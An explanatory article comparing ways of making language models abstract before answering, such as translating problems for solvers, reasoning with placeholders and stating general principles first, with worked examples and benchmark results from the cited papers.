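# Does abstraction before prediction improve language-model reasoning? Solvers, placeholders and general principles compared

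## What it means to abstract before answering

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most likely continuation of a question is usually an answer, so the model can work on arithmetic, logic puzzles and timetables. Its accuracy depends a good deal on what it writes before the answer.

*Abstraction* here means restating a problem, or knowledge useful for solving it, in a form that leaves out particular details, before answering. People often do this with hard problems. A schoolchild turns a story about trains into an equation, and a physicist asks which law applies. Researchers have devised several ways to make language models do something similar. The alternative is *direct reasoning*, in which the model works from the problem to the answer in ordinary language, with no required abstraction and no outside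 program. Researchers disagree about which gives better results, and how the two compare has changed as models have improved.

### Direct reasoning

In the simplest form of direct reasoning, the model gives the answer immediately. Any calculation must then happen in a single forward pass, one run of the text through the network's layers, which tightly limits what the model can work out. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies such passes only on problems of one or two steps, because models often fail even simple problems that need more. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write out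 its solution, and 5.2% when trained to give only the final number.

A model's *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps it writes in ordinary language before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such steps without further training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the written steps are that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 16% to 47%. Wei and colleagues also found that replacing the steps with a row of dots, or placing them after the answer, did about as well as using no steps, so neither the extra computation nor the reminder of relevant knowledge explains the gain by itself. They also tested a form of abstraction,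 in which the model wrote only an equation before the answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where the hard part for those models was getting from a wordy question to the right equation.

A *reasoning model* needs no worked examples because its developers have trained it, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, DeepSeek-AI trained its model R1-Zero on problems with known answers. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, without prescribing how it should reason. During training, the chains of thought grew longer and came to include checking and fresh attempts, and accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Models of this kind are now often the baseline for testing whether abstraction helps.

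### Solvers and constraint satisfaction

A *solver* is a conventional program, such as an equation solver, a theorem prover or a constraint solver, that computes an answer from a formal description. In *formalise-then-solve* methods, the model translates the problem into a formal language or code, and a solver or interpreter computes the answer. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, illustrate this with the toy problem of seating Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. The model writes down the people, the chairs and the two rules, and the solver finds a seating.

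Even writing this much down requires a choice of interpretation. Two of the six possible seatings fit if "left of" means anywhere to the left, but only one fits if it means immediately to the left. A solver cannot determine which meaning was intended.

The seating puzzle is a small *constraint satisfaction problem*, which consists of variables (here, each person's chair), a domain of possible values for each variable (1, 2 or 3), and constraints on which values may go together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. Scheduling a meeting or planning a trip through several cities can take the same form. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of 1,000 such problems. They are logic grids in which clues such as "The person who likes milk is Eric" determine who lives in which house with which drink, hobby and so on. A puzzle with N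 houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids, and exactly one fits the clues. There are 216 possible grids for a three-by-three puzzle and about 1.4 × 10^17 for a six-by-six one. Checking a proposed grid is easy whatever its size, but finding the right one may take a great deal of trial and error, which constraint solvers do well.

### One problem, four ways

Mia has 20 red beads and 35 blue beads, and she needs 90 beads in all. How many more does she need? The answer is 35, which is coincidentally also the number of blue beads.

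A plain chain of thought might read, "Mia has 20 + 35 = 55 beads. She needs 90, and 90 − 55 = 35, so she must get 35 more." The model produces every figure itself, so a mistake in the 55 would carry through to the final answer.

To use a solver, the model names the unknown and states what must hold:

20 + 35 + x = 90

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, returns x = 35. The model has not added or subtracted anything, or worked out the order in which to do so. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) encourages this style with an example program in which each sentence of the problem appears, in order, as a comment above its formal version.

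The third way keeps the steps but replaces their results with *placeholders*. In chain-of-abstraction, from *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning* (Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2024), the model would write that Mia has [20 + 35 = y1] beads and therefore needs [90 - y1 = y2] more. SymPy then solves the two equations together and replaces y1 with 55 and y2 with 35. The model plans the steps and their order, and leaves only the arithmetic to a tool. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) also hides the given numbers. Mia's 20, 35 and 90 become in0, in1 and in2, and the model has to produce an expression equivalent to in2 − (in0 + in1) without seeing the values.

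Last, the model can begin with the general principle that a missing part equals the whole minus the known parts. It then applies the principle to the case, where the whole is 90, the known parts are 20 and 35, and the missing part is 35. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as step-back prompting. The model does the arithmetic itself, without an outside program. The principle is almost too obvious to state in the bead problem, but starting from a principle is more useful for, say, a physics question where several laws might seem to apply.

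The methods compared here differ in what they leave out. The equation leaves out Mia and her beads but keeps the numbers. Chain-of-abstraction leaves out the computed results, AbstRaL also leaves out the given values, and the principle leaves out everything about the case. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) uses "abstract chain-of-thought" in an unrelated sense, to mean reasoning in a short string of invented tokens that have no meaning in any human language. The purpose is to use fewer tokens, up to 11.6 times fewer, and the string restates nothing that a reader or solver could use.

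### Three promises

Papers on these methods tend to claim higher accuracy, greater robustness and more trustworthy answers together, but a method can achieve one of these without another.

Accuracy is the share of problems answered correctly. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up under a *surface change*, which alters names, numbers, wording or irrelevant detail but leaves the method of solution the same. The *robustness gap* is the fall in accuracy from the original problems to the changed ones. A method that scores 90% on the originals and 80% on the changed versions has a gap of 10 points, but it is still more accurate on both sets than a method that scores 70% on each and has no gap.

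Gao and colleagues argue in *AbstRaL* that abstraction should narrow the gap because two differently worded questions can share one abstraction, so a model that finds it should answer both. If Mia becomes Omar, her beads become stamps, the numbers change, and the question adds that Omar's sister owns 12 marbles, in2 − (in0 + in1) still gives the answer once the new numbers are substituted. The argument assumes that the model will find the same abstraction behind both wordings, which only a test can confirm.

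"Robust" has other meanings in this literature, which adds to the confusion. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early system that pairs a language model with four kinds of solver. Pan and colleagues call their method robust because its lead over chain of thought grew from 7.1% on problems needing no deductive steps to 39.4% on those needing up to five. This result concerns harder problems and doesn't directly show how the method handles reworded ones.

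The remaining promise is an answer that somebody can check. A reader can compare 20 + 35 + x = 90 with the story and does not need to check SymPy's algebra. Pan and colleagues say that the reasoning is faithful provided that the formulation is correct. Suppose the model overlooks the blue beads and writes 20 + x = 90. The solver returns 70 with no error message. This is a *translation error*, a formal description that runs but does not match the problem. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, inspected a sample of faulty programs by hand and found that most of the errors of meaning were wrongly stated constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time. The guarantee also fails if the model works out the answer beforehand and writes a program that only prints it, such as "print 35", because the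 reader then has no reasoning to check.

Pan and colleagues conflate two of the promised benefits, accuracy and faithfulness. They report an average improvement of 18.4% over chain of thought and take it to show that solvers greatly improve faithfulness, by which they mean that the conclusion follows from the steps before it. The figure is good evidence of greater accuracy, but a model can reach a right answer by steps that do not support it, and a wrong answer can follow validly from a wrong formula. The better evidence for faithfulness is the way a solver works, which does not depend on how many answers are right.

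### The break-even rule

For accuracy alone, a little arithmetic shows what abstraction has to achieve. Let *a* be the probability that the abstraction is right, *b* the probability of a right final answer after a right abstraction, and *c* the probability of a right final answer after a wrong one. Overall accuracy is then

ab + (1 − a)c

and abstraction pays if this exceeds *d*, the accuracy of direct reasoning on the same problems. Take a model that writes the correct equation 85% of the time, with a solver that never errs (b = 1) and no way of recovering from a wrong equation (c = 0). Its accuracy is 0.85. That beats a direct accuracy of 0.70 and loses to one of 0.95, although the abstractions are equally good in both cases.

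If b is greater than c, the rule is equivalent to a > (d − c)/(b − c), so even a perfect abstraction cannot help when d is higher than b.

Each of these quantities can vary within a single method. The value of *a*, for example, differed between models when Cheng and colleagues asked for the symbolic expression behind a GSM8K problem with no chain of thought. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 45.7% right, and a Qwen model with 32 billion got 76.8%.

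With a solver, *b* is close to 1 and nearly all the risk lies in *a*. With step-back prompting, most of the risk lies in *b* instead. On high-school physics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that more than 90% of the remaining errors arose after the model stated its principle. Since overall accuracy was 73.2%, faulty principles caused errors on fewer than 3 questions in 100, and *b* was at most about 0.76.

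The value of *c* can be above zero if the system has another way to reach an answer. Logic-LM falls back on chain of thought whenever a formula fails to run. On puzzles from the US law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulas ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. Overall accuracy was still 43.0%, compared with 35.1% for chain of thought alone. If "the formula runs" replaces "the abstraction is right", the rule gives almost the same figure: 0.326 × 0.600 + 0.674 × 0.351 = 0.432. Without the fallback, the system would have scored about 20%, well below chain of thought alone.

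The quantity that has changed most is probably *d*. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial true-or-false deductions, Pan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 85.0% with a solver and 83.0% by chain of thought, while the stronger GPT-4 scored 83.2% and 98.8%. Chain of thought improved enough to overtake the solver, whose accuracy barely changed. Every formula GPT-4 wrote ran, so failed programs cannot explain why the solver fell behind. He and Wang found a similar reversal on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. CodeLlama-13B, a small model specialised in code, solved 22.1% of them by chain of thought and 38.9% by writing Python for a solver, whereas GPT-4o solved 94.6% by chain of thought and 87.7% by writing Python. The comparison is not quite even, because the small model had a worked example of the program to imitate and GPT-4o did not.

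## The case for translating the problem and letting a solver answer

Language models read ordinary language well, but they are less reliable at long, exact work in which one slip can spoil the result. A solver can test thousands of combinations without a mistake, but it cannot read a problem written in ordinary language. People who favour formalise-then-solve methods conclude that the model should translate the problem into a formal language and leave the solver to find the answer.

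Pan and colleagues describe this as changing the model's task from solving a problem step by step to representing it in symbols. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (November 2026) describes the method in much the same way, with the model handling the language and the solver searching with guarantees that the model's own reasoning lacks. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) similarly advises that models that write code should state the problem for a solver instead of writing their own search procedure.

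*Position* (2026), a paper on constraint problems, makes the stronger claim that only deterministic methods, and hybrids that pass the problem to a symbolic solver, can certify that an answer meets its constraints. That seems right for methods that produce an answer and a guarantee together. But once the constraints are written down, a few lines of code can check a language model's answer. Proving that no other answer fits, or that no answer exists, is much harder, and a solver is far more useful for that.

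### From arithmetic to whole plans

The earliest of these methods handed over little more than the arithmetic. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, short for "program-aided language models", had OpenAI's code-writing model Codex produce a Python program, which an ordinary interpreter then ran. The worked examples in the prompt contained programs but no final answers, so the model left the calculation to the interpreter. For Mia's beads, it might write:

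```
red_beads = 20
blue_beads = 35
beads_needed = 90
answer = beads_needed - (red_beads + blue_beads)
```

Gao and colleagues found that meaningful variable names were critical because they tie each line of code to something in the question. They also made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits, which an interpreter can add as easily as a small one. Codex solved 23.1% of these problems by chain of thought and 61.2% by writing programs.

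Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed nearly the same method in the same month in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They argued that language models make arithmetic mistakes, cannot solve complicated equations, and are inefficient at repeating an operation many times. As an illustration, suppose a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, which is far too low for a current model. Its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Errors build up in the same way at any accuracy below 100%. A program can do all 50 additions with a short loop, which the model has to write correctly only once.

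Across seven sets of questions, the programs raised Codex's average accuracy from 56.7% to 68.9%. One of the largest gains came on FinQA, a set of finance questions, where accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to large numbers, often in the millions, which the model miscalculated. The stronger GPT-4 also improved, from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K. He and Wang later found the opposite for GPT-4o. They gave it no worked examples, whereas GPT-4 had several, which may explain part of the disagreement.

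To write a program like the one for Mia's beads, the model still had to plan to add the red and blue beads first and then subtract the total from 90. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem-solving into parsing the text, planning the steps and executing them. In chain of thought the model does all three, and in PAL the interpreter takes over only the execution. SatLM gives the solver the planning too. The model writes the facts and the question as logical constraints, and Z3, a theorem prover from Microsoft, works out the steps to the answer.

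If planning is the difficulty, SatLM should help most on problems whose wording does not suggest the order of the steps. Ye and colleagues tested this on GSM-Sys, the GSM8K problems whose human-written solutions use systems of equations. SatLM solved 69.4% of them, while PAL-style programs solved 43.4%. On GSM8K as a whole, SatLM solved 71.8% and PAL-style programs 72.7%. Most school problems describe events in roughly the order in which a pupil would calculate them, so there is little planning for a solver to take over.

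Logical deduction also needs planning, since a reader has to decide which premises to combine. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has models translate deduction questions into first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements such as "every person who reads a book gains knowledge". The theorem prover Prover9 then returns "true", "false" or "uncertain". LINC collects ten translations of each question and takes the most common answer, because any single translation may be faulty.

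LINC did very well on ProofWriter, a set of artificially generated facts and rules. On FOLIO, where experts wrote the questions in more natural language, it made no significant difference to GPT-4's accuracy, which was 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought. But when LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. It also answered "uncertain" more often, partly because translation can lose information.

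The table gives one result for each method, comparing the same language model with and without the solver. The results are from 2022 and 2023, and the models were much weaker than current ones.

| Method | Formal language | What computes the answer | Model and test | With solver or interpreter | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, from Gao and colleagues | Python | Python interpreter | Codex, GSM8K | 72.0% | 65.6% |
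| Program of Thoughts, from Chen and colleagues | Python | Python interpreter, with SymPy for equations | Codex, GSM8K | 71.6% | 63.1% |
| SatLM, from Ye and colleagues | Logical constraints in Python syntax | Z3 | Codex, GSM-Sys | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| Logic-LM, from Pan and colleagues | Four languages; here, constraints | Four solvers; here, python-constraint | GPT-4, LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 87.6% | 75.3% |
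| LINC, from Olausson and colleagues | First-order logic | Prover9 | GPT-4, ProofWriter | 98.3% | about 72% |

### Inside Logic-LM

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), groups SatLM, LINC and Logic-LM as methods with a common workflow. A model translates the problem, a solver works on the translation, and the system turns the result back into ordinary language. Logic-LM also tries to repair translations that fail.

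In the first step, formulation, the prompt explains the grammar of a formal language and gives examples that pair each formula with the sentence it translates. The model then identifies the objects, facts and rules in the new problem and writes them in that language. Given five books on a shelf and the sentence "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book", it should give each book a position from 1 to 5 and write blue_book > yellow_book. Pan and colleagues chose a language and a solver for each set of questions in advance, so the model did not have to.

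The solving step involves no language model. For an ordering puzzle, the Python package python-constraint searches for positions that satisfy every constraint. It might return "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3". In the interpretation step, fixed rules or another language-model call turns this output into "the convertible is the oldest" and matches it to one of the multiple-choice options.

When a formula will not run, the system tries to repair it by sending the model the formula, the solver's error message and some examples of common mistakes with their corrections. It repeats this until the formula runs or the system reaches a limit on attempts. On FOLIO, repair raised the share of GPT-3.5's formulas that ran from 66.7% to 84.3%. Accuracy among the formulas that ran rose much less, from 61.8% to 64.3%, and for GPT-4 it fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can show that a bracket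 is missing, but not whether the formula means the same as the sentence.

Repairing a translation can replace a visible error with a hidden one. *Logic-LM++* (Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna, 2024) gives an example in which the model's first translation of "No young person teaches" would not run. The repaired version ran, but it meant that all young people teach. The paper's system includes the original problem in the repair prompt, then asks the model to compare the old and new formulas, and goes back to the old one if the new one is no closer to the problem's meaning. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on FOLIO from 78.9% to 84.8% but left it unchanged on ProofWriter. The comparison depends on the language model's judgement, so it has none of the solver's guarantees.

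Pan and colleagues report that Logic-LM has an average gain of 18.4% over chain of thought, which is a relative figure. GPT-3.5's average accuracy across their five sets of questions rose from 52.0% to 61.1%, or about 9 percentage points. GPT-4's rose from 69.6% to 74.5%, or about 5 points.

### A seating puzzle and two mistakes

Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, counting from the left. Ann is somewhere to the left of Bob, and Cy is at neither end. If A, B and C stand for their chair numbers, the model should write:

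```
A, B and C are each 1, 2 or 3
A, B and C are all different
A < B
C ≠ 1
C ≠ 3
```

The last two lines leave only chair 2 for Cy. Ann and Bob must then have chairs 1 and 3, and A < B puts Ann on the left. The solver returns Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3. The second line, which prevents two people from sharing a chair, is not in the story, so the model has to supply it.

Suppose the model mistranslates "left of" as "immediately left of" and writes B = A + 1 instead of A < B. Cy has the middle chair, so Ann and Bob cannot be neighbours, and the solver reports that the constraints have no solution. This signals that something went wrong, so the system can request a new translation or fall back on another method.

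If the model reverses the relation and writes B < A, the solver returns Bob 1, Cy 2, Ann 3. This is a translation error like the one with the blue beads. The solver gives no warning because the wrong answer is the only one that satisfies every constraint it was given. Pan and colleagues show GPT-4 making this kind of error in an ordering puzzle, where it confused "below" with "above" and wrote Dan > Eve.

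A missing constraint may also show up as extra solutions. If the model leaves out C ≠ 3, the seating Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3 also fits. SatLM treats a description with several solutions as ambiguous and gives no answer. It also gives no answer when the constraints contradict one another or the solver returns an error.

Such warnings are useful, but they don't test whether the translation is correct. Ye and colleagues found that SatLM declined to answer 10.0% of the questions on GSM-Sys and got 20.6% wrong, so about two thirds of its failures came without a warning. Warnings caught a larger share of its failures on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, where it declined 24.0% and got 7.7% wrong. PAL-style programs gave many more wrong answers on GSM-Sys, 52.5%, because an interpreter detects only code that fails to run.

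### Why size should favour the solver

The work of translating a seating puzzle grows roughly with the length of its text, while the number of possible answers grows much faster. Three people can sit in a row in 3! = 6 orders, and ten people can sit in 10! = 3,628,800. Yet a puzzle with ten people and a dozen clues needs only ten variables, a rule that nobody shares a chair, and a dozen constraints. A clue such as "Ann is left of Bob" becomes one constraint however many other people there are.

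A clue that puts Cy in chair 2 rules out nine tenths of the 3,628,800 possible orders at once, and a model reasoning in ordinary language can use it just as a solver can. But the model has to keep track of each consequence, and every further step is another chance to make a mistake. Olausson and colleagues observed this on ProofWriter, where GPT-3.5 using chain of thought did no better than guessing on proofs of more than one step. With LINC, it was almost perfect at every length they tested, up to five steps.

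Errors compound in translation too. If a model translates each line correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it translates a whole 100-line description correctly only 37% of the time. Systems that use solvers do lose accuracy on larger problems. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) describes one with a repair loop that scored 84.0% on a set of constraint puzzles called ZL-XL and 72.2% on a harder set, ZL-XXL.

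No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly, and Cheng and colleagues warn that current solvers can take weeks or months on a complex one. The scaling argument therefore holds only if the model translates long descriptions almost perfectly and the solver finishes.

### Planning with 100 blocks

The strongest recent evidence for the argument comes from *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses 200 problems from BlocksWorld, a classic planning task in which a single hand moves numbered blocks, one at a time, from one arrangement of stacks to another. The problems have between 5 and 100 blocks.

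The researchers tested two reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model without reasoning training. Each model tried the problems both by writing the full sequence of moves itself and by translating the starting arrangement and the goal into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, so that a conventional planning program could find the moves. The researchers supplied the rules of the game in both cases.

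By 30 blocks, all three models were at 20% accuracy or worse when they planned directly. Translation was much more reliable. Gemini translated every problem correctly up to 100 blocks. Qwen's accuracy stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100, often because it added facts about the starting arrangement or left out parts of the goal.

Jiang and colleagues then had Qwen formalise the problem in parts. Qwen first wrote the heading and the list of blocks in one call. It then saw one sentence of the description at a time and wrote one line of PDDL for each, and the system joined the lines. Qwen's accuracy at 100 blocks rose from 30% to 100%. This suggests that Qwen could translate each sentence and had trouble only with the length of the whole problem.

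The researchers arrived at the 100% by comparing the model's file with the correct one and counting an exact match as a valid plan, on the grounds that every BlocksWorld problem has a solution. They would normally have run the planning program and checked that its moves reached the goal, but the program ran out of time on large problems. Exact matching is a strict test of translation, since it rejects even a differently written file with the same meaning. But it does not show that the solver found a plan for the largest problems, so the study supports the first half of the scaling argument much better than the second.

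BlocksWorld problems can also be solved without search, because the study did not require the shortest plan. A model could reach any arrangement by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up. The failures of direct planning are therefore better evidence of trouble keeping a long sequence of moves free of errors than of trouble finding a clever solution.

The descriptions also helped the translators because they followed a fairly regular template, with each sentence corresponding to a line of PDDL. An earlier study, *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024), found that sufficiently large models did better by formalising than by planning directly, but that their performance fell as the descriptions became more natural.

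A short description can also describe a very large problem. "All the odd-numbered blocks are in one stack" is a single sentence, but with 100 blocks it takes dozens of lines of PDDL. Jiang and colleagues wrote problems like this for four planning domains. Direct planning almost always failed, and ordinary translation often lost accuracy as the problems grew, because the model had to write out every line. In a domain about serving sandwiches to children, Gemini translated 80% of the problems correctly and DeepSeek 90% when there were 300 children, but neither could finish with 1,000.

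The remedy was to have the model write a short Python program that generates the PDDL file. A loop can then produce the hundred lines about blocks, so the length of the model's output once again depends on the length of the description. With this method, the strongest models kept their full accuracy across the benchmark. On the larger sandwich and lift problems, DeepSeek used 1.5 to nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens for ordinary translations as for these programs.

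## The case for reasoning with placeholders instead of values

PDDL and first-order logic have strict syntax, so one misplaced bracket can stop a solver from running. Placeholders are less demanding because the model still reasons in ordinary language and replaces only the results of its steps with symbols such as y1.

The main argument for reasoning with placeholders is that the plan of a solution rarely depends on the values. Mia's bead problem takes the same addition and subtraction whether she has 55 beads or 87. A model that learns from ordinary worked solutions has to separate the method from the particular results. Training examples that leave out the results should therefore teach it more about how the steps fit together. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason for chain-of-abstraction, and they expect strategies learned this way to hold up better when the values change.

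Another argument for placeholders concerns tool use. In Toolformer, a 2023 method for training models to use tools, the model pauses while generating text to call a calculator or search engine, and continues when the result arrives. This is awkward when one call depends on another, as often happens in multi-step problems. With placeholders, the model can refer to y1 in its second step before any tool has found the value of y1. The model has to plan how the calls connect, and it doesn't have to wait for each one.

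The idea is slightly older than chain-of-abstraction. In *ReWOO* (2023), a model writes a complete plan in which labels beginning with #E stand for evidence that tools will fetch later. Another model call then answers the question from the plan and the evidence. *ReWOO* relies on a prompt rather than the further training used in chain-of-abstraction. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) presents *ReWOO* as a representative starting point for systems that plan first and call tools afterwards.

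### How chain-of-abstraction works

People do not normally write solutions with the results left out, so Gao and colleagues had a larger model, LLaMa-70B, rewrite existing solutions as training examples. One example in its prompt concerns flowers that cost $9, a pot that costs $20 more and soil that costs $2 less. The ordinary solution works out $29 for the pot, $7 for the soil and $45 altogether. The rewritten solution has [20 + 9 = y1] for the pot, [9 - 2 = y2] for the soil and [9 + y1 + y2 = y3] for the total. The larger model must use the same placeholder each time a result reappears, which makes the links between steps explicit.

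A tool then checked each rewrite. For mathematics, an equation solver computed the bracketed operations, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that led to the right answer. About 76.6% passed, leaving 5,579 problems from GSM8K and 677 single-step problems from another dataset, ASDiv.

Only 15.9% of rewrites passed for the Wikipedia questions, which came from HotpotQA and usually require facts from two articles. To pass, the searches in a rewrite had to return the articles listed as the sources of the answer. The pass rate was about 31% for questions that compare two things and about 12% for "bridge" questions, where the result of one search supplies the terms of the next. The examples that passed are therefore ones on which the search engine works well.

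The researchers used these examples to fine-tune, or further train, LLaMa models. The best 7-billion-parameter version was fine-tuned on only about 2,000 mathematics questions, and training took about two hours on eight graphics processors.

When the trained model is given a new problem, it writes the whole chain before any tool runs. In mathematics, SymPy then fills in the results, as in the bead problem. Wikipedia questions need two tools, a search tool and a program that recognises names. One such question is where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* lives. The first step searches for the film's director and returns an article, y1. The second tool then picks out the person named in that article, Adriana Trigiani, as y2. The last step searches for where y2 lives and returns an article that mentions Greenwich Village. A second fine-tuned model reads the completed chain and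 writes the answer.

### Results on LLaMa-2

The main comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on ordinary chains of thought, which include the results. GSM8K problems closely resemble the training data, which includes no problems from SVAMP or MAWPS, two other collections of arithmetic word problems.

| Version of LLaMa-2-Chat-7B | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, eight worked examples in the prompt | 24.0% | 51.3% | 76.3% |
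| Fine-tuned on ordinary chains of thought | 35.4% | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Toolformer, fine-tuned on mathematics problems | 36.0% | 47.6% | 74.4% |
| Chain-of-abstraction, with a model solving the equations | 35.0% | 51.5% | 77.4% |
| Chain-of-abstraction, with SymPy | 38.3% | 54.2% | 82.1% |

Chain-of-abstraction with SymPy did best on all three sets. Its lead over ordinary fine-tuning was about 3 points on GSM8K, 7 on SVAMP and 9 on MAWPS. The lead was larger on the two sets further from the training data, which is consistent with the argument. Within GSM8K, it was 0.3 points on problems with one or two steps and 6.7 points on problems with four.

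The gains were smaller with a 70-billion-parameter model. Chain-of-abstraction scored 62.3% on GSM8K, 73.4% on SVAMP and 91.9% on MAWPS, compared with 60.5%, 70.4% and 88.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The lead on GSM8K also shrank to 1.7 points (40.8% against 39.1%) when the 7-billion-parameter model answered each question 16 times and its most common answer counted. A larger model and a majority vote presumably each remove some of the mistakes that chain-of-abstraction would have prevented.

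On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter chain-of-abstraction model answered 28.2% of questions correctly, against 22.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all of this gain came from bridge questions, where accuracy rose from 14.2% to 21.0%. But the model with ordinary fine-tuning had no search engine and had to write out the relevant articles from memory. FireAct, which trains a model to alternate between reasoning and searching, is a fairer comparison and scored 26.2%. With 70 billion parameters, chain-of-abstraction scored 34.9% and a Toolformer trained on HotpotQA scored 33.9%.

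Gao and colleagues found that chain-of-abstraction was on average 1.47 times as fast as earlier tool-using methods in mathematics and 1.33 times as fast on Wikipedia questions. With chain-of-abstraction, the 7-billion-parameter model took 1.9 seconds to answer a HotpotQA question, compared with 2.35 seconds with Toolformer and 2.7 with FireAct. The method is faster because the tools run after the chain is complete, while the model starts on the next question. On GSM8K, it was slightly slower than ordinary fine-tuned chain of thought, which uses no tools and writes no bracketed placeholders.

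Five experts from the research group also marked answers to 200 GSM8K questions without knowing which model produced them. They found arithmetic errors in 25.2% of the answers after ordinary fine-tuning and in none from chain-of-abstraction. Reasoning errors, such as misunderstanding the question, fell from 67.8% to 60.4%. The drop in reasoning errors is better evidence for the placeholder view, because an equation solver cannot correct a misread question.

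The arithmetic figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the answers with arithmetic errors probably also contained a mistake in reasoning. Otherwise, eliminating those errors from a quarter of the answers would have raised accuracy by far more than 3 points.

### Taking away the solver

To separate the effect of the placeholders from that of the solver, Gao and colleagues replaced SymPy with another copy of LLaMa-2-Chat-7B, fine-tuned to solve the equations. The fourth row of the table gives the results.

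On GSM8K the advantage disappeared, with the placeholder version scoring 35.0% and ordinary fine-tuning 35.4%, so planning with placeholders did not help by itself on problems like those in the training data. On SVAMP and MAWPS, however, the placeholder version still led by 4.6 and 4.0 points, about half of the full gain. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to plan its steps better.

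The first row of the table suggests a more modest explanation. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 51.3% on SVAMP and 76.3% on MAWPS, almost the same as the placeholder version without the solver. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered both scores, and fine-tuning with placeholders avoided that drop. This is useful to anyone fine-tuning a model, but it is much weaker evidence that the model learned a more general way to solve problems.

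Another of the paper's experiments counts against the stronger claim. When the researchers left single-step ASDiv problems out of the training data, chain-of-abstraction's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 44.4% on SVAMP and from 82.1% to 73.3% on MAWPS, even with SymPy. A model that had learned how solutions fit together should not need practice on single-step problems. Accuracy dropped more with ordinary fine-tuning, though, to 35.3% on SVAMP and 59.6% on MAWPS.

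These models are also old. LLaMa-2 came out in 2023, and even its 70-billion-parameter version solved far fewer GSM8K problems than the 94.6% that He and Wang measured for GPT-4o with chain of thought. A solver can correct more errors in a model that often gets its sums wrong. When Gao and colleagues retested chain-of-abstraction on newer Qwen2.5 models for *AbstRaL*, it scored below plain chain of thought on unaltered problems.

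Chain-of-abstraction is also limited by its need for fine-tuning. A strong model can write programs for a solver with only a prompt, but fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, a set of rewritten solutions and a tool that can check them. The extra work was probably justified for a model as weak as LLaMa-2-Chat-7B, which solved only 20.6% of GSM8K when Gao and colleagues prompted it to write programs in the style of PAL, fewer than with prompted chain of thought.

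*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to write their reasoning as a computational graph, an executable network of operations in which the result of one feeds into the next. The paper describes the trained models as more efficient and more faithful than models that reason in free text.

### Purpose first, then details

Abstraction can also organise a chain of thought without hiding any values. In *Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train models to state each part of a solution in general terms before going into detail. They compare this to deriving the general formula for quadratic equations and then substituting the coefficients of a particular equation.

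Their actual format is usually simpler. Suppose a question lists several foods and asks how many pieces of fruit there are. Each numbered step begins with its purpose, such as identifying the fruits or adding up their numbers, followed by the particular fruits and numbers. If the model answers in Python, it divides the program into functions, each with a comment explaining what it does, and calls them from a main function. Together, the comments and the main function outline the solution.

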